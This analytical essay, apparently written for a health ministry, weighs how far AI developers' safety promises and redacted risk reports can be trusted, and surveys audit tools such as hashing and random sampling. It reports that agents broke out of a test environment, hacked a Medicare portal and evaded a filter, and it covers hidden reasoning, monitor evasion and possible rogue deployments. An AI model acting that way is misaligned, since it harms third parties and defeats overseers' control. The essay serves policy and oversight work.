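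In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks how much Anthropic broke its promises and how much it benefited from making them. The benefits may have been considerable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice. He doesn't mention the pause pledge, but a promise like that can attract staff and customers for years before the developer has to give anything up to keep it.

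Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but warmed to it because they think being honest about constraints is better than maintaining a commitment the company won't follow. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a wider pattern: companies seem to drop commitments whenever they conflict with releasing a model. But the group tracks changes and violations, so its list is a poor guide to how often companies keep their commitments under the same pressure.

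The ministry cannot count the pause pledge as kept or broken, because the developer never had to act on it. A developer that revised every demanding promise just before it had to act would have no broken promises on its record. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, suggests a stricter way of counting in remarks that appear in the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He would count only outcomes and give no credit for an "uncashed promise". This seems right for the ministry too, although it would leave very few demanding promises to count.

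It also helps to know who can change a promise, and how quickly. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. It doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect, so anyone relying on the old version might get no warning. The people in charge can also change. Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

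Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances. It would do so if it had, or would soon have, a highly capable model and there was clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. It would also do so if there was strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had strong safeguards. Anthropic decides for itself whether these conditions hold. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic completed one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic kept that promise, but it was fairly easy to keep because Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result.

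### Acts that cost something

OpenAI held back its own work several times in the late summer of 2026. In July its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authority.

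Outsiders could confirm very little of this. A customer can see whether a model is on sale but not why the developer is holding it back, and outsiders cannot see a halt in training. News agencies differed on the reason for the September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that had got past an internet filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which might make later pauses easier to check.

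Even if every detail is true, an opportunist might have done much the same. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, and politicians were asking questions. A model that exceeds its authority would also be risky to sell. If a reliable developer would certainly have shelved the release, and an opportunist would have done so in seven cases out of ten, the decision raises the probability that the developer is reliable from 50% to only about 59%.

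Anthropic's delay in November 2026 looks like better evidence, because no incident forced it. Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits its users' intentions and human values). It would also move more than 100 extra employees to safety work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's argument that six weeks is a substantial delay when only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him calling the delays "costly".

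Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, a paper gain of roughly $90 billion for a company worth around $1.3 trillion. Share prices move for many reasons, and losing its lead could still hurt the company later. But if investors reward a developer for announcing a delay, an opportunistic developer also has a reason to announce one.

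Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. In at least one case, another party knew what had happened. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. This is stronger evidence than a pause that only the company can see, because the Pentagon had no obvious reason to help Anthropic look principled.

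Anthropic's track record does not show that the company knows what its customers do. According to the institute, reporters later asked Amodei whether the model had played a part in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used it, but said the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

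### Breaches that come to light late

A developer's track record can include only the breaches that somebody finds and reports. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. It failed to get non-public data from one government website, then hacked into another, a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

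OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency saw the message until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

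The harm appears to have been small. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

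OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough" and that it is better to inform people even when the information is incomplete. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

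This admission may count in OpenAI's favour, since the company reported something it could perhaps have hidden. But it has notified more than 100 organisations of similar incidents, and concealing one case would have been risky once so many others were known. The slow notice is not strong evidence of bad faith either, because slow notices are common. In 117 of 165 cases, Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took 50 days or more to report a data breach to the privacy regulator after learning of it, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. This is only a rough comparison, because the two kinds of notice have different purposes.

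The public also depended on its own government to disclose the breach. A week after the email arrived, the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. A citizen trying to judge OpenAI's record that week could not have known there was a breach to look for.

A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability when some breaches stay hidden. If only half of an opportunist's breaches come to light, an opportunist that keeps 30% of its burdensome promises will appear to keep 65%, because half of the 70% it breaks go unnoticed. The table gives the probability that a developer is reliable, again starting at even odds.

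| Share of promises an opportunist keeps | Promises apparently kept | If every breach comes to light | If half of breaches come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 63% | 56% |
| 30% | 1 | 77% | 61% |
| 30% | 2 | 92% | 70% |

The promise not to train on patient data is worse in this respect than anything in the table. If no breach ever came to light, an opportunist's record would look exactly like a reliable developer's, and the probability that the developer is reliable would stay at 50% no matter how many years passed.

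### Reputation

So far the opportunist has kept a fixed share of its promises. A shrewder one would decide whether to keep each promise, knowing that its customers were watching. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson (*Reputation and Imperfect Information*) and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*) worked out how such a party would behave.

In their central example, a firm with shops in many towns faces a new competitor in each town in turn. A price war would cost the firm more than sharing the market, so it has no reason to fight in the last town. By the same backward reasoning that undid the promise about patient data, it has no reason to fight in any of the others. But if the competitors think there is a small chance that the firm always fights, an ordinary firm benefits from fighting early on because it might pass for one that always fights. Competitors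 then stay away until only a few towns remain.

The same reasoning applies to promises. Suppose the ministry renews its contract each year only if the chance of a breach that year is at most 5%. An opportunist is certain to break its word in the final year, so the ministry will renew for that year only if it is at least 95% sure that the developer is reliable.

The ministry can be a little less sure the year before. An opportunist now has some reason to keep its word, because doing so would earn it another year of trust. Suppose the ministry's confidence in the developer is p, and a kept promise would raise it to exactly 95%. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance that the developer keeps the promise must be p/0.95. The ministry needs this chance to be at least 95%, so p must be at least 0.95², or about 90%. With n years left, the ministry needs confidence of at least 0.95ⁿ. If the ministry starts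 at even odds, it should sign only if at least 14 years remain.

Suppose 20 years remain. For the first six, an opportunist that cares enough about future business keeps every promise, just as a reliable developer would, so the ministry is still only 50% sure that the developer is reliable. In the last 14 years an opportunist occasionally breaks its word, so each kept promise makes the ministry more confident. If the developer has kept every promise, the ministry is 95% sure by the start of the final year. Its trust is then at its highest, but an opportunist that has kept its word until then is certain to break it that year.

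The model assumes that both sides know when the relationship will end and that the ministry notices every breach. Neither is likely to be true. If nobody knows the end date, an opportunist may behave well for longer, but the ministry won't know when to be more careful.

Developers built their track records up to 2026 while they needed customers, investors, recruits and the goodwill of governments. An opportunistic developer would have behaved well for much of that time, and a power shift could remove its reasons for doing so. The ministry would learn more from how a developer treats people it no longer needs. It could ask a hospital that has moved to a competitor whether the developer deleted the hospital's records as promised, and whether the hospital could check.

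## What can be learned from a partial disclosure?

The ministry can also read what the developer has published about its own models. Besides the system cards that accompany new models, some developers publish risk reports, which set out the dangers of their systems and the evidence that the developers have contained them. Both kinds of document are incomplete, because the developer chooses which tests to describe and may redact passages before publication. The ministry can sometimes learn a good deal from the fact that something is missing.

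### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) studied sellers who can withhold evidence about their goods but cannot fake it. Suppose the quality of a developer's model is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The developer has proof of the number and can show it for free. Customers know the proof exists and will pay whatever they expect the quality to be.

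If every developer kept quiet, customers would expect a quality of 50. A developer with a score of 80 would therefore gain by showing its proof, as would any other developer above 50. Customers would then realise that the silent developers average only 25, so those between 25 and 50 would gain by showing theirs too. The average of the rest would fall to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only a developer with a score of 0 had nothing to gain. Economists call this process unraveling. If it worked perfectly, the ministry could treat every missing test result as the worst possible result.

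Unraveling stops early if disclosure has a drawback even for high-quality developers. Suppose that showing the proof also helps competitors, which lowers the developer's payoff by 10 points. A developer of quality x then gets x − 10 if it shows its proof. If everyone below x keeps quiet, customers expect a silent developer to have a quality of x/2. The two amounts are equal when x is 20, so every developer below 20 keeps quiet, and customers can't tell a developer of quality 19 from one of quality 0.

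Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), showed that unraveling also stops early if customers aren't sure that the developer has any evidence. Picture 200 developers, half of which never ran the test. Those 100 have nothing to show, and their average quality is 50. Developers with poor results can hide among them. If the ones below x do so, there are x of them, with an average quality of x/2, and the average for everyone who is silent is

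(100 × 50 + x × x/2) / (100 + x).

A developer of quality x is indifferent between speaking and keeping quiet when this average equals x, which happens when x is about 41. Developers with proof of a lower score keep quiet.

Customers also have to be suspicious of silence. If half of them assumed that a silent developer was average, every developer below 33 would stay silent. The table gives the results for these cases and two others.

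| Situation | Developers with evidence who keep quiet | Average quality of all silent developers |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free and everyone knows the evidence exists | Only those at 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure costs 10 | Below 20 | 10 |
| Disclosure costs 40 | Below 80 | 40 |
| 1% chance that the developer has no evidence | Below 9 | 9 |
| 50% chance that the developer has no evidence | Below 41 | 41 |
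| Half of customers take silence for average quality | Below 33 | 17 |

Even a 1% chance that a developer has no evidence lets the worst 9% hide by staying silent. When disclosure costs 40, silent developers are only 10 points worse than developers in general, so customers learn very little from silence. The ministry should therefore be most suspicious of a missing result when the developer almost certainly has it and could publish it cheaply.

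### What developers publish

The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, shows how much one leading company leaves out. The center's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on whether they have published particular facts. The report covers OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. On the first 29 questions, which are about training data, labour, computing power and environmental impact, OpenAI scored one point, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners could block it. It had not published the size of its training data or the amount of computing power it used, and it got no credit for writing that its "rigorous filtering" maintained data quality.

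Many of these gaps have little to do with safety. A customer doesn't need to know how much water a company used to train a model. But OpenAI also gave no information about which data from its own products it had trained on, or how it had told users about this. The health ministry would want those answers from any developer that promised not to train on patient data. OpenAI has made that promise to American hospitals, but the hospitals have no published list of training sources to check it against.

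If a developer can't estimate its energy use, perhaps because a cloud provider hasn't supplied the figures, the index sensibly still gives it the point for explaining what it lacks and why. A developer can also get a point for stating that a contract forbids it to reveal what it paid for data. The ministry could copy this rule by accepting "we never ran that test" as an answer but not a blank. A developer that ran the test and got a bad result would then have to lie to appear not to have run it.

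Developers sometimes publish bad news. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had been off for eleven months in 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), points out further admissions, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

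These admissions are evidence that the report was more than advertising, but weaker evidence that Anthropic left out nothing worse. In the model, a developer with a score of 25 will show proof of its score if customers would otherwise assume it was 10. A company with several embarrassing facts can make the same calculation about each one. It will publish those that readers would suspect anyway or that might leak, but it has less reason to publish a problem nobody would think to ask about.

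### Why the missing details may matter most

In its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it redacts text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Security is a related reason to redact, since a full description of how a company monitors its models would help anyone trying to evade the monitoring, possibly including the models.

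These are all good reasons to withhold information, but they apply to much of the evidence an outsider would need to judge the risk. Knowing how much more computing power went into a new model than into the last one would help a competitor, but it would also help anyone trying to predict whether the new model can do something dangerous that the last one couldn't. The details of a training method are valuable to imitators, but they also help to show whether the training could have taught the model to hide its reasoning.

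The work of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that assesses the risks of advanced AI, provides evidence of this overlap. In 2025 Anthropic let METR read the full text of a report on the risk of sabotage by two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions, such as secretly undermining safety research, that a model takes on its own and that help bring about a later catastrophe. Most of Anthropic's cuts did not affect METR's assessment. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the only ones that did concerned the increase in computing power behind Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Both were commercially sensitive. METR needed the first to judge how capable Opus 4 was, and the second to judge whether the report's conclusions also held for Opus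 4.1.

This makes redactions hard for outsiders to interpret. A developer would remove a secret worth a lot to competitors whether it was reassuring or alarming, like the developers in the table who face a cost of 40.

### A reviewer who has read the full text

Someone who has read a redacted passage can tell the public whether it matters without revealing what it says. Cryptography can prove some facts about hidden data, but someone has to read a passage to judge whether it weakens an argument.

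METR assesses redactions by how much the developer has cut, whether the stated reasons are true, whether the cuts strike a fair balance between the developer's interests and the public's, and whether they affect any of METR's disagreements with the report. In the 2025 review, it also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, which is useful because readers then know there is something to ask about. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing material on computing power, and readers of the final version could at least see that METR had received an estimate.

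METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) did the same for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five cuts, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four intellectual-property cuts contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the public-safety cut was made partly for operational security. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little effect on METR's conclusions.

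A member of the public can conclude from this only that, if METR is honest and competent, the five gaps do not conceal a reason to reject the report. But METR had doubts about the rest of the text. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it was unsure about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its testers. Its confidence also rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

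METR also could not check everything it read. In 2025 it had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, a good way to catch misrepresentation. It had interviewed one such employee by the time of publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers, which the public has never seen.

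### Omissions that nobody marks

METR's verdict on the five cuts also did not cover facts that were never in the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic told METR various things in private correspondence during the review, and METR did not assess whether the report should have included them.

METR's review describes problems that Anthropic disclosed in its own work. Anthropic had scanned Opus 4.6's training environments for any that rewarded the model for seeking power, but the scan failed to run on 4% of them. A basic manual check suggested that these were no worse than the others. Anthropic also told METR about methodological problems in a test of how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. The mistake had made the model look more dangerous, so it hardly served Anthropic's interests, but it left METR slightly more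 inclined to expect undiscovered problems in the other experiments.

Sometimes the developer doesn't have the evidence until someone asks for it. Modern models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can monitor that text for signs of trouble. But if training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out while still behaving badly. In 2025 Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on its models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Without METR's question, the public would have read an incorrect statement that Anthropic apparently believed.

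A summary can conceal as much as a redaction. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and it reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how Anthropic reached that result. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%. Five people initially chose a higher one. Anthropic contacted them, and four then agreed that the model did not meet the threshold, but the fifth never directly answered the question.

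Anthropic's report contained no marked redactions for METR to assess here, but a reader of the original sentence would have been much more confident than the survey justified. A respondent who thought there was a 40% chance would have given the same answer as one who thought there was almost none. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed that the risk was very low only because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence.

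### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic wrote the reports described so far, and METR commented on them. In May 2026 METR published its own report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to a wide range of unpublished information. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

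METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its unpublished information could appear in public. No company had a right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made small edits in response, for accuracy or to add information.

The report opens with a "redaction summary statement," in which METR assures readers that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. This is strong assurance about the conclusions but says little about what else was removed. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the material highly relevant to the risk, a judgment it acknowledges was subjective. Companies had several interesting supporting details removed without a note.

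Any company could also have withdrawn without the public finding out, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its information. It could apparently have read METR's private report on it first. If another developer is absent, readers can't tell whether METR never approached it, it declined, or it saw its results and withdrew. This is Dye's problem again, so absence from the report is almost no evidence against a company. The four companies in the report all chose to stay, so their results may be better than those of the industry as a whole.

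METR writes that its dependence on good relationships with the companies affected both its decision to offer a silent exit and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

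These admissions give a reader little reason to doubt the main finding, which was unflattering to the companies. They matter more to a customer, such as a ministry choosing between two developers. The ministry would want to know which one monitors its agents better, and METR deliberately avoided making that comparison easy. The terms may also have been necessary. A company that feared a public failure might not have joined a voluntary pilot unless it could withdraw quietly, and METR would then have had less to report.

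### When the conclusion depends on secret evidence

Later in 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. The missing parts included the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

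Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what was driving the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, and so increase the danger that METR was warning about. The argument is plausible, but it would also justify secrecy about almost any important finding, because stronger evidence that something accelerates AI research is also more useful to a competitor.

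METR estimated that Anthropic's development was going about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's findings were not reassuring, so Anthropic had clearly not used its redactions to suppress all bad news. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic were both uncertain about what it meant. Outside scientists who might have interpreted it differently could not see it.

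Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her personal views, had objected to this kind of secrecy six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that the public will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, it is hard to tell a careful investigation from a lenient one, which makes it easier for a developer to get away with hiring a lenient evaluator. Outside scientists also have less to gain than a developer's employees from moving fast. Cotra accepts that confidential information and limited time make complete openness impossible.

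Letting outside experts read the evidence would help the ministry even if none of its own staff could interpret it. The ministry could then rely on several experts who had reached their views independently, rather than on one organisation's verdict.

### Questions to put to a redacted report

The ministry can put these questions to the developer, or to whoever reviewed the report.

- Did the developer mark every cut and give a reason for each? If it did not, readers can't tell a redaction from a test that never took place.
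- Would the conclusion still hold without the hidden evidence? A reviewer who has seen the full text should be able to answer this even if it can't reveal anything else.
- Was the reviewer free to report an important cut? Apollo Research, which began assessing OpenAI from the inside in November 2026, can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
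- Could the developer have blocked the review altogether? It could in the case of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, who worked for METR under older terms. Anthropic removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions, but if Anthropic had used its veto, there would have been no review for the public to read.
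- What did the reviewer see besides the report? The statement by Jurkovic and colleagues that there were no redactions covered only their own review, which they based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could look for weak arguments in it, but they had little means of discovering what its writers had left out.
- Which tests did the developer run and not mention? A reviewer can't answer this by comparing two versions of the same document, so the ministry should ask the developer for a complete list, including the tests that failed to run.
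- What were the exact question and the possible answers? This would have exposed the problem with the employee survey without revealing any trade secret.
- How old is the evidence? In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it described.

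## Can a claim be checked without seeing everything or matching the developer's skill?

When a developer redacts a report, the ministry has to take a reviewer's word for what the hidden passages contain. Some claims require less trust, because some answers are much easier to check than to produce. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they could check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 in a minute, without knowing how anyone found the answer.

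### Questions that a cheat can't prepare for

Suppose Ana can't tell red from green. She has two balls that look identical to her, and Ben claims that one is red and the other green. Ana hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks Ben whether she did. If Ben's claim is true, he can answer correctly every time. If the balls are the same colour, he can only guess, and the chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Ten correct answers therefore give Ana strong evidence of a difference she can't see.

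In an interactive proof, a "prover" of unlimited ability tries to convince a "verifier" who has limited time but can ask random questions. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. According to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025), such a proof needs two properties. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement with high probability (completeness), and no prover can convince the verifier of a false one except with low probability (soundness). Soundness makes the idea attractive to a weaker party, because a developer's greater skill doesn't help it prove something false.

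The same approach works for much of the arithmetic inside AI models, which is mostly multiplying grids of numbers (matrices). Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. In a check that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s, the verifier picks a random column of 1,000 zeros and ones. She multiplies the second grid by this column, multiplies the first grid by the result, and checks whether the answer equals the claimed product times the same column. That takes about three million multiplications. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so it has at most about a 3% chance of passing five such checks.

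People also make mistakes when they check claims. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a human who questions an AI model about a claim. Each extra question makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also gives the human another chance to wrongly reject a true one. If an official wrongly rejects 2% of good answers, and one rejected answer is enough to reject the claim, a true claim will be rejected about a third of the time over 20 questions.

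Random questions also vary a lot in how likely they are to expose a false claim. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an organiser checks a conference schedule against one randomly chosen requirement, such as a speaker being free at a certain hour. If there are 200 requirements and the schedule breaks only one, a single check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the problem. Ana's question had an even chance of exposing a false claim.

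### A claim precise enough to check

Ana also knew exactly what would count as a wrong answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, note that the classical results on interactive proofs assume a computation with an exact mathematical description. Whether a long legal contract is sound depends on human judgement, so those results don't cover it. They prove that a verifier can still check such an answer with few human judgements, provided the answer would stay the same even if a small share of the judgements were wrong. A contract that one bad clause would ruin doesn't meet this condition. Many safety claims probably don't either, because one dangerous answer among millions may be enough to cause harm.

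The wider effort to make developers' statements checkable owes much to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). Dozens of researchers from AI companies, universities and policy groups wrote the report, which grew out of a 2019 workshop. They defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. They recommended institutional tools such as outside audits, software tools such as audit trails, and hardware tools such as secure chips. One of their opening questions was how a user could verify the privacy of an AI system that translates sensitive documents, which is close to the ministry's problem. They also acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

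The tools described below can check a precise claim, such as "the model with this digital fingerprint scored below 20% on this test", but not a vague one like "this model is safe". Someone then has to work out separately whether a low score on that test means that the danger is low, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper.

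### Sealing the records

A developer can use a cryptographic commitment to prove that it hasn't altered an unpublished record. Suppose that on 1 March it runs its test log through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. In June it gives the log to an auditor, who hashes it again and compares the two strings. If anyone has changed even one digit of the log since March, the strings won't match.

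*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. Someone could still guess the contents, though. If the file contains only "pass" or "fail", a competitor can hash both words and see which matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, and revealing the number only when it reveals the file. It can also hash each record separately and combine the hashes, so that it can later reveal one record and keep the rest secret.

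A commitment would have been useful in Anthropic's survey on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. If Anthropic had published a hash of the 16 original answers before contacting anyone about them, a reviewer could later have confirmed which answers had changed.

Hashing takes very little computing power, and ordinary software has relied on it for decades. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that companies could be keeping detailed registries of their training within a year. But the developer writes the records, so they may have been false when it sealed them. It could also seal several versions and open the most flattering one, unless the parties agree that only one entry counts. Or it could refuse to open the record. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a country that won't cooperate has something to hide, and the ministry's contract could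 include a similar rule.

### Checking a random sample

An auditor can check whether sealed records are true by repeating some of the work. Suppose a developer has divided the log of a training run into 10,000 segments, and 100 of them (1%) are false. The auditor picks 300 at random to repeat. The chance that all 300 are true is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. If only one segment is false, the chance of finding it is 300 in 10,000, or 3%.

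In general, if k of N segments are false and the auditor checks s of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| False segments out of 10,000 | 300 checked | 1,000 checked | 3,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% | 97% |
| 100 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The size of the log hardly matters when the share of false segments is fixed. If 1% of ten million segments were false, 300 random checks would still find at least one about 95% of the time, so a small auditor can check a huge training run for widespread cheating. Rare cheating is much harder to catch. If one segment in 10,000 were false, the same 300 checks would find one only about 3% of the time. This matters little when a developer claims to have followed an expensive procedure throughout, because faking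 so few segments saves very little. But one segment might be enough to train on a small country's patient records, and with a 3% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than 33 times the gain to deter the developer.

The auditor must draw the sample after the developer has sealed the log, in a way the developer can't predict. Lim and Yong (2026) show in *Seal, Then Sample* that if a computer derives the sample from the sealed records, a cheat can fabricate a record, seal it, see which parts the auditor would check, and try again if those parts would expose the fabrication. With the small language model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. At that speed, a cheat with a 5% chance of escaping each draw would succeed in about a quarter of a second on average. The remedy is to take the random numbers from a public source after the sealing.

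Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, built a system of this kind for customers who pay a company to fine-tune an existing model (train it further) on their data. The company records measurements at every step and regularly saves the full training state. To check a step, the auditor restores the last state saved before it and reruns the training from there. The results must match exactly, and in tests they matched for 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In a separate random audit of a 7-billion-parameter model, the prototype caught a false report.

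Xia and colleagues also tried checking steps more often when their measurements looked odd. They set each audit to have at least a 90% chance of picking a step the company had tampered with. In two cases where the company changed how strongly the model learned from each step, the audit took 49% and 67% less time than purely random checks. It took 38% longer where the company skipped steps, because the skipped steps didn't look odd. To decide how many steps to check, the researchers had to know what kind of cheating to expect, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

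The auditor in this system sees the model and the training data. That suits a customer that supplied the data, but a leading developer would be very unlikely to show a ministry so much of its main model. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust, which would report only whether the results matched. In 2024 they thought this was one to five years away. They add that physical access can often make up for missing technology, so inspectors could read the code if the developer let them in.

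### Work that nobody logged

An auditor can only sample what is in the log. If the developer trained a second model on other computers and never recorded it, the auditor could check all 10,000 segments and find nothing wrong.

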